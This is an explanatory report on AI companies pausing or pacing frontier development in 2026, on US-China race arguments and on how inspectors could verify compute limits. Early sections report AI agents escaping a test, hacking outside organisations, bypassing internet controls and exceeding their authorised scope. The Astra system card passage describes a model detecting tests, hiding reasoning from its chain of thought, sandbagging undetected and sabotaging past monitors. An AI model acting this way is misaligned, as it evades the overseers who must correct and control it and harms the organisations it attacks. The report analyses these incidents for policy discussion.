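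| OpenAI: training and evaluation of its most capable models, in September | Safety and security work | Until it had more safeguards |
| OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Unauthorised behaviour in tests | Open-ended |
| Anthropic: the first stage of training its next model, from November | A higher standard of safety | At least six weeks |

The first break-in happened in July, when OpenAI's models escaped from a controlled test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, along with four other services. OpenAI then stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters where they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model is rewarded for succeeding at tasks.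 Fortune (2026) reported in August that smaller training runs and evaluations continued, as did work on products for customers.

Anthropic also paused some AI training in the summer after break-ins by its model, Claude. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* says that staff reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations. The company had resumed most reinforcement learning by the start of September, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

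News agencies gave different accounts of what led to OpenAI's September pause. The Press Trust of India traced it to an agent that had bypassed internet controls on 20 September and questioned an outside chatbot. The Associated Press linked it to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed American government websites. A few days later, Reuters said in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that GPT-6.1 Astra had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. OpenAI kept selling that model's predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, and on 29 September it updated the predecessor's safety report with information about "dots", always-on agents that use Astra.

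The companies have said a good deal about the time and resources that safety work takes, but have not put a dollar figure on it. OpenAI mentioned "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that monitoring its models takes about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company had paused a quarter of its production engineering projects during a security sprint. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security and was moving more than 100 others. We can't tell from these accounts how much ground either company lost to the other.

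Anthropic's November delay applies to pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data. Smaller-scale work continues. According to Profile.ru's *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель*, Amodei said in a footnote that this work would recover part of the lost time but by no means most of it.

The delay looks smaller when compared with how much the company has recently sped up. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If all progress stopped for six weeks and then continued at this doubled speed for the other 46 weeks of the year, the company would still advance 77% further than in a full year at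 the old speed.

### Whether rivals followed

Anthropic's and OpenAI's summer pauses overlapped, but each company was responding to break-ins by its own models. Both then kept releasing advanced models despite public calls to slow down, according to a Washington Post report cited in The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*. A few hours after Anthropic announced its delay on 30 November, OpenAI published a proposal for shared limits but did not announce a matching delay.

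OpenAI was much quicker to copy a less demanding measure. In September, Anthropic committed to using "embedded evaluators", outside experts who work inside a company with nearly the same access as its employees. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* recounts that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, soon said his company would do the same.

Amodei calls this kind of copying a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says he encourages it by asking recruits who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to explain their reason to the companies they turned down. Once a few recruits have done this, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

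Competitors can copy each other's precautions as well as their weapons. But the precautions that have spread so far are ones a company can take without falling behind, and those that would put it behind seem likely to be weakened. Anthropic's rivals copied its safety policy, and both OpenAI and Anthropic later added exceptions for competition. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the temporary pauses were a good first step, but that the industry needed predictable, verifiable pacing instead of ad hoc decisions.

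### The release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than a week after restarting the large training run. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI built Astra with its largest training run yet, on more than 100,000 specialised chips. Astra was also the first model OpenAI rated "Critical" for hacking. OpenAI explained in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

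80,000 Hours accuses OpenAI of going ahead with this release after its testers had reported that they could not judge the model's safety. It gives two reasons for their doubt. Around half the time, Astra detected that it was being tested, so its good behaviour might have been a response to the test. It also wrote much less in its chain of thought, the written record of its reasoning, when told that people were reading it.

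OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, supports much of this reasoning. OpenAI found that Astra had more control over its chain of thought than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was less likely to write anything incriminating there. When testers instructed it to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately underperform without being detected, and it sometimes committed sabotage that the monitors missed. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a warning that a model isn't proven reliable in every setting just because no failures have been observed.

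The same report also contains contrary evidence. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. OpenAI also set traps modelled on the Hugging Face incident to test whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its task. Sol attempted this in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. These results are encouraging, but a model that recognised the traps would also have produced them.

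OpenAI therefore released a model that it judged safe enough, with monitoring and restricted access to the most advanced hacking abilities, but admitted that its tests could not rule out failures elsewhere. The stronger claim, that testers told OpenAI they couldn't judge Astra's safety, comes from 80,000 Hours, which blames competition for the release. That is plausible because delay gives rivals a chance to win customers, but a company with no rivals would also have been keen to sell the model from its largest training run.

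### Two proposals for pacing

Amodei's first essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), appeared nine days after Astra. He had become convinced that companies must slow down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and the Hugging Face incident had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet. He thought slowing down in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about these dangers from them. Now he believed an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

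His plan has three steps: embedded evaluators, coordination between companies in democratic countries, and an attempt at coordination with authoritarian governments. The evaluators matter most for the race between companies, because they make verification possible. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* points out that, from outside, a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks exactly like one where it is answering questions about recipes. An evaluator inside could tell the difference, which would let companies quickly see what their rivals are doing. Restraint depends on this in Fudenberg and Koh's first model.

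In the second essay, Amodei asked for a law requiring companies to assess the risks of their models, accept independent tests and embedded evaluators, limit how far AI builds its own successors, and pace their progress. Under his proposals, a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop the next one, and regulators could block training, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. He still considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because an authoritarian state might then build it first.

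*'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, in The Free Press Journal, quotes Altman, who had already said in September that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". That remark is in some tension with the exception in OpenAI's 2025 policy. Altman also said that companies should not wait for a law. He said OpenAI now writes a "safety case", an explicit argument that the work is safe, before training runs that it expects to make a model much more capable.

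In their essay of 30 November, Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how much smarter than people AI may become. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved. A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. They wanted shared standards so that the more cautious companies would not be put "at a competitive disadvantage" (quoted in Mint's *'People must remain in control of future'*).

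To set the thresholds, they suggest using perplexity alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the *N* words of a text the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*_*N*, its perplexity is

(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*_*N*)^(−1/*N*).

A model that gives every correct word a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words each time. A better model has a lower perplexity, so a limit on intelligence would be a minimum perplexity.

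Diario TI lists several problems with the proposed limit. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A company could therefore stay within the limit and still make its models much more capable. OpenAI's own figures come from its internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. The essay also doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it.

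Altman and Brockman would rely on an agreement between companies, while Amodei wants the law to bind them all. Both proposals assume that a company acting alone will find it hard to hold back. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI says it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards. On that account, an agreement would not solve the main problem unless companies could verify that the others were complying.

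### Why they held back

The simplest explanation for most of the pauses is that something had gone wrong. In four of the five cases, the company had just found its models breaking into other people's systems, evading its controls or acting without permission. As with the gun that bursts and kills its own crew, much of the harm falls on the company that adopts the technology. It could face lawsuits, angry customers and new regulations, so it has reason to stop and fix the problem even if it cares little about the public.

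Others suspect a commercial motive. David Sacks, then a White House adviser, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of using fear to win regulations that would suit it. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, reports the charge but judges that Anthropic's leaders weren't faking their concern. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei about the dangers of a commercial race, but notes that Anthropic was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for everyone to slow down. The leading company benefits if the whole field slows down.

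The details only partly fit this suspicion. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Amodei as wanting states to be free to pass stricter laws than the federal one, and companies to remain liable for harm even when they obey the rules. A company that wanted protection from regulation would usually ask for the opposite, although a rich company can bear strict rules more easily than a small one. Altman said in September that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's share sale (Martin, *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*).

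Anthropic raised $81 billion by selling shares on 19 November and announced its delay eleven days later, too late to help that sale. Martin had expected financial markets to discourage companies from slowing down, and AI shares did fall in the week after Amodei's first essay. But Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9% on the day it announced the delay. One day's trading is weak evidence, especially as the shares had already recovered by about 24% from a low on 25 November, but it does show that investors don't always punish a delay.

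The November delay is the best evidence of voluntary restraint. Anthropic acted alone, the delay lasted six weeks, which is half of a three-month lead, and Amodei said that no incident had prompted it. Even so, Anthropic's motives were probably mixed. One purpose was to protect the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, from theft. Anthropic had found more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, and a company whose main asset is its models has a commercial reason to fix those. The delay also came when Anthropic was ahead, which is when its revised policy gives it the most freedom to delay.

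Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's record is mixed, because it sometimes accepts a short-term disadvantage to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't. He also objects that the company has to race towards superintelligence to lead a race to the top, and so draws its rivals into both races.

Martin says a "collective fatalism" in the industry also influences these decisions. People there tend to believe that if someone can invent a technology, someone eventually will. If Martin is right, companies talk about pacing and rule out stopping partly because they believe in technological determinism. Competition and the belief in it would then produce much the same behaviour, so the companies' conduct would be a poor guide to how strong the competition is.

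### What a delay of six weeks can show

A company that delays a model for six weeks still expects to release it. Suppose the model would earn 1 point a week for 100 weeks and then become obsolete. A six-week delay costs 6 points if no customers leave, and about 15 if a rival permanently takes a tenth of them during the delay. Abandoning the model costs all 100. A company that accepts the delay has shown that it will give up 6 or perhaps 15 points for safety, but the strong version of the competition argument is about whether it would give up 100.

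The figures are invented, but the difference between delaying and giving up would be large with any plausible figures. The biologists who paused their experiments before the Asilomar conference also delayed their work rather than giving it up.

Pauses may also set companies back further as AI speeds up research. At present, a company that stops for a month falls about a month behind. If its rival's AI could do three months of today's research in a month, the same pause would put it three months behind, and the gap might keep growing as the rival's AI improved. 80,000 Hours gives this as a reason not to rely on voluntary restraint. The danger would probably be greater by then too, which could make companies more willing to pause. We can't tell from the pauses of 2026 which effect would be stronger.

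To know that a company would forgo a capability, we would need to see it refuse to sell something customers want while a rival sells it, and keep refusing as its losses grow. GPT-6.1 Astra isn't yet such a case. Few customers would want an agent that exceeds its instructions, so OpenAI had commercial reasons to hold the model back, and it had another model to sell. Altman and Brockman have said that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control over the future. That refusal would be permanent, but it requires no sacrifice until OpenAI could build such a system and make money from it.

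Anthropic came closer to a test in the summer of 2022, when it had about 50 employees and had just trained the first version of Claude. The model was far more powerful than anything Amodei had seen before, and he decided not to release it, partly because he didn't want to start a race. About three months later, OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and the race began anyway. TIME estimates that holding Claude back probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. The company released Claude the following year, and by March 2024 it had what was by some measures the most capable AI system available to the public. Waiting didn't ruin Anthropic, but it delayed the race by a few months at most, and Anthropic began selling its own product after a rival was already selling a similar one.

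## The United States and China: would slowing AI mean losing?

American AI companies compete mainly with one another, but politicians who refuse to slow them down usually cite China as the reason. In September 2026, after Amodei had called for the industry to slow down, Donald Trump told reporters that the United States was leading China and he wanted to keep it that way. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he said, according to a TechRadar feature on pacing.

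The claim that slowing AI would mean losing to China applies the competition argument to a whole country. It justifies refusing to slow down only if an American slowdown would let China catch up, and if China catching up would be worse than the dangers of going faster.

### Whether both countries are racing

American leaders say they are in an AI race. The Trump administration called its AI plan of July 2025 *Winning the Race*, and wrote that the country was "in a race to achieve global dominance". In 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence, as Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) recount in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. According to an interview published by Fudan University, three successive American administrations have treated China as their main rival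 in AI.

Chinese plans put more weight on using the technology. The main targets in China's "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 are for adoption, with AI agents and smart devices reaching a penetration rate of over 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The government also wants to lead in innovation, and in 2017 it set out to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. According to Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026), the United States leads in software and agents, while China leads in AI for physical machines.

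Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, argued in 2025 that the story of a race between the United States and China for global dominance began as a fiction and largely remained one. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes him as saying that almost nobody outside the West promotes the strong versions of this story, and that many of its promoters stand to benefit from investment or looser regulation. He thought the actual race to artificial general intelligence was mainly between American companies.

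If American leaders believe they are in an AI race with China, their policies can help create one. In October 2022, the United States began restricting China's access to advanced AI chips, which gave Chinese leaders a stronger reason to build a chip industry that does not depend on foreign suppliers. But American policy can explain only part of their effort, because they had set targets for self-sufficiency as early as 2015.

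People who think the rivalry is real can point to what Chinese companies say and do. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that the ultimate goal was superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. A White House memo accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI from American companies, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, says China trails closely enough to believe it can catch up.

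Both accounts could be right, because Chinese companies may be trying to catch up with the most advanced models even if their government hasn't decided to race for superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues conclude that China does not yet appear committed to such a race. This weakens the case for an American crash programme, but it doesn't show that the United States could slow down without losing its lead. A rival that only wants good, cheap models could still overtake a leader that stopped for long enough.

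It is also unclear how much the leading country would gain. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* disputes that the winner takes everything, and notes that the most-used model in the coding tool Cursor changed nearly every month in 2025. That is good evidence that customers switch models readily, but Trump's advisers worry more about military power. Rendall and colleagues report that analysts disagree about the military advantage too. Some fear that advanced AI could find an enemy's submarines and so disable its nuclear deterrent, while others expect countermeasures or espionage to make any such advantage brief.

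### How much China gains by following

In late 2026, ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese politics and technology, examined how a slowdown by American companies would affect Chinese AI. It estimated that Chinese developers were about 6 to 7 months behind, and would be about 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American work.

ChinaTalk compares Chinese companies to a cyclist who rides close behind another to face less wind. One way they follow American companies is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that Chinese developers had collected about 16 million exchanges with its models, and that MiniMax collected about 13 million of them. Followers can also read about methods that Americans have already proven, or wait a few months and buy the same training data for much less, and some may steal secrets.

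The estimate of the present gap comes from the research group Epoch AI, which found that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average. The estimate of the gap without copying relies on work by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. The leading American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as their Chinese rivals, which should put them about 13 months ahead, based on past trends. The institute estimated that copying through distillation lets Chinese companies make up about half of that lead, or 6.5 months.

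On these figures, extra computing power brings diminishing returns. Sixteen times as much computing power is four doublings, so each doubling accounts for a little over three months of the 13-month lead. If American companies gave up half their computing power, they would lose only about a quarter of that lead. American chip controls are therefore less powerful than they may seem. If China lost two-fifths of its computing power, it would fall back by only about two and a half months.

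A US slowdown also leaves China with less to copy. Suppose copying always lets China close half of the lead that the United States would otherwise have from its computing power. If the United States gives up six months of progress, the lead without copying shrinks from 13 months to 7, and the actual lead shrinks from 6.5 months to 3.5. If copying made no difference to China's speed, the same slowdown would shrink the 6.5-month lead to half a month.

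| Progress the US gives up | US lead if China keeps its pace | US lead if copying recovers half the gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| 3 months | 3.5 months | 5 months |
| 6 months | 0.5 months | 3.5 months |
| 12 months | China leads by 5.5 months | 0.5 months |

So if the assumption about copying is right, the United States could give up about twice as much progress before losing its lead. Slowing to half speed for a year, and so giving up six months of progress, would then significantly reduce its lead without eliminating it.

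### Two ways to slow down

In the first of two policies ChinaTalk considers, the government or AI companies would limit the inputs to AI development, such as computing power or the use of AI to automate AI research. ChinaTalk expects the United States would then lose a good part of its lead, but probably not all of it.

A temporary limit is much safer for the leading country than a permanent one. If American computing power stood still while China's doubled every year, the sixteenfold American advantage would be gone in four years.

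Under the second policy, companies would keep developing models at the same speed but test them for longer before releasing them. If they held each model back for an extra six months, Chinese companies would get their examples six months later, so the real gap might stay the same or grow. The public gap could look smaller because the best American models would be unreleased. American companies would lose some revenue, though ChinaTalk doubts that all of it would go to Chinese rivals.

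But ChinaTalk itself says that delaying releases isn't pacing, because capabilities would keep growing inside the companies. A delay could protect the public from a model that criminals might misuse, but it would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during a test.

Some safety rules need not slow AI development much. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* lists proposals that would make the largest companies publish their safety policies, protect whistleblowers, and test whether their models can help attack infrastructure or make biological weapons. It describes these measures as relatively cheap. Politicians who cite China against every kind of regulation are therefore treating a few tests and reports as if they would slow development as much as a pause.

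### Why the estimate could be wrong

The weakest part of ChinaTalk's estimate is the share of China's progress that comes from copying. Based on computing power alone, Chinese companies should be 13 months behind, but the observed gap is about half that, so something else is helping them. Copying would explain the difference, but so would better use of scarce chips, and an American slowdown wouldn't make Chinese companies worse at using chips. ChinaTalk finds the second explanation unlikely, because companies with more computing power can run more experiments and so should find more ways to use chips better. That is reasonable, but ChinaTalk acknowledges that there is little direct evidence on distillation.

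American companies are also trying to stop distillation. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its measures have cut the data distillers collect by 90–99%, although it expects attackers to find ways around them. If the measures keep working, China should fall further behind. The United States would then have more room to slow down, but doing so would no longer slow China much, because China would already be unable to copy most of what it once did.

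ChinaTalk may understate the present American lead. Epoch counts from a model's public release, but American companies often use their best models internally for months before then. ChinaTalk estimates that this adds about two months, which would make the gap closer to nine months.

The estimate also relies on how computing power affected progress when people did most AI research. As with the companies' pauses, a country that slows down could lose more ground once AI does much of that research. This is a serious problem for the first policy, since automated research is one of the things it would limit.

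Observers also disagree about how close China is in agentic coding, where a model writes and tests software by itself. ChinaTalk thinks this is where China is closest, and that it may be the most dangerous ability because it helps with both hacking and AI research. Gradient Flow's *China's AI Strengths Are Real. So Are the Structural Drags Behind Them* finds that the American lead in coding agents is large and doesn't appear to be closing.

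Other estimates leave less room to slow down. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, said in June 2025 that China might be only three to six months behind. If the lead were three months and copying still recovered half the gap, the United States could give up six months of progress, instead of 13, before China drew level. Asia Society found that the Chinese models launched around the Lunar New Year in 2026 were within a few per cent of the leading American ones. When the Chinese model Kimi K3 appeared in July, a guest on *Kimi and Xi*, an episode of the podcast ChinaTalk, said that Americans in the field had believed they were pulling further ahead and were now a little afraid.

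These are mostly judgements about the size of the gap, and they provide little evidence of how a slowdown would change it. Benchmarks can also make a follower look closer than it is. Jie Tang, a co-founder of the Chinese company Z.ai, predicted in June that China would match Anthropic's Claude Mythos before the end of the year, according to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*. Anthropic had an early version of Mythos by March, so even if Tang is right, China could be up to nine months behind on that model.

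Together, the estimates make it hard to defend the claim that any American slowdown would hand the lead to China. Under most of them, the United States could probably pause for a few months without losing its lead. Trying to gain the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for would be much riskier without China's agreement.

### What the two governments have said

Trump said in September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and vowed never to "stifle" AI (Associated Press, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*, 2026).

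The Chinese government also criticized the American calls for a slowdown, describing them as "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook", according to TechRadar. It may have objected more to Amodei's reasons than to slowing down, since he had written in the same essay that a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the United States and the world. Chinese leaders have little reason to join a slowdown that would keep China behind.

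Even so, officials from the two countries were talking. Beijing confirmed plans for a formal dialogue after Trump's visit in May, and both governments worried about terrorists and criminals misusing AI, according to *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (South China Morning Post, 2026). *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that they held their first session in September, while Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails.

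After Xi Jinping visited Washington that month, both governments announced a continuing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for warning each other of incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements, which are almost identical except for the dialogue's name. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI, and China called it the "AI Dialogue".

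The channel still lacked basic rules in mid-November. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which ones to share with each other.

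Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed AI should never launch a major military operation without a human involved. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* reports that the Chinese foreign ministry's account mentions keeping AI under human control but no specific military limits. Xi had already agreed with Joe Biden in 2024 that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

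Frudd (2026) reports in *Bessent* that Trump announced "joint guardrails" the next day but added that "whoever wins SI wins". Trump told Fox News that he was open to "reasonable" regulation, but not if it destroyed trillions of dollars of value. Bessent said that the military agreement had nothing to do with competition and that the United States had to stay ahead.

Three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department had tightened its limits on advanced chips and on Chinese companies' use of chips in foreign data centres. China called this a breach of the two leaders' understandings and threatened countermeasures. But on 24 November it extended its suspension of some curbs on mineral exports, according to The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. The two presidents plan to meet again in Miami on 14 and 15 December, Sky News Arabia reports.

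So far, the two governments have agreed to measures that require little sacrifice, since neither would gain much from an AI starting a war by itself or from learning late about an accident. Neither has accepted a limit on how capable its models may become. McGuire thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship allows.

### What inspectors could check

TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance with the military agreement. Compliance would be very hard to check, because a commander's decision leaves little for an inspector to examine. A limit on training powerful models would be easier to check, since training them takes many specialised chips and a lot of electricity.

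*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) sets out three tasks for inspectors. They would have to make sure that known data centres keep the rules, that new chips go only to monitored sites, and that nobody has a large hidden stock of old chips. Koopmanschap and Barten are from the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on dangers from AI.

Proposals for monitoring known data centres include resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and rerunning some of the declared work to check that the results match. Inspectors could also slow the connections between chips. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), includes such limits to help distinguish banned training from the permitted use of existing models. If these measures left doubts, the operator could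 cut power to the data centre.

Tracking new chips is feasible because so few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the most advanced processors, the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print their finest features, and three companies make the high-speed memory they need. A factory for frontier chips would be too large and complex to build in secret today, so these chips, like enriched uranium, are hard to produce without being noticed.

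Finding hidden chips is the hardest task. Epoch has used public sources to locate data centres that hold about 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, although it looked only for large sites. It could link about 15.7 million chips to the companies that owned them. Many of the others belong to smaller known companies, but hundreds of thousands or even millions have no known owner. Satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones.

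This limit matters more as training becomes more efficient. Suppose a dangerous training run needs 100 megawatts today, and better methods cut that by two-thirds each year. The same run would need about 11 megawatts after two years and less than 4 after three, so satellites might no longer find the site. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to fail before the other two tasks do. An agreement could therefore be easier to verify if governments made it soon, while they could still account for most of the chips and before smaller sites became dangerous.

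Much of this is untested. Koopmanschap and Barten assume that a full set of inspections would work, and they leave out ordinary consumer chips. They also do not consider whether either government would let inspectors from its main rival into buildings that hold some of its most valuable secrets.

American policy may also make a future agreement harder to verify. Chip controls help the United States keep its lead, but they encourage China to make its own chips. Bessent says China is ordering few of the Nvidia chips it is still allowed to buy, though he thinks it is probably many years behind. If China catches up, inspectors would need access to its factories as well as to the few foreign companies that now supply nearly everyone.
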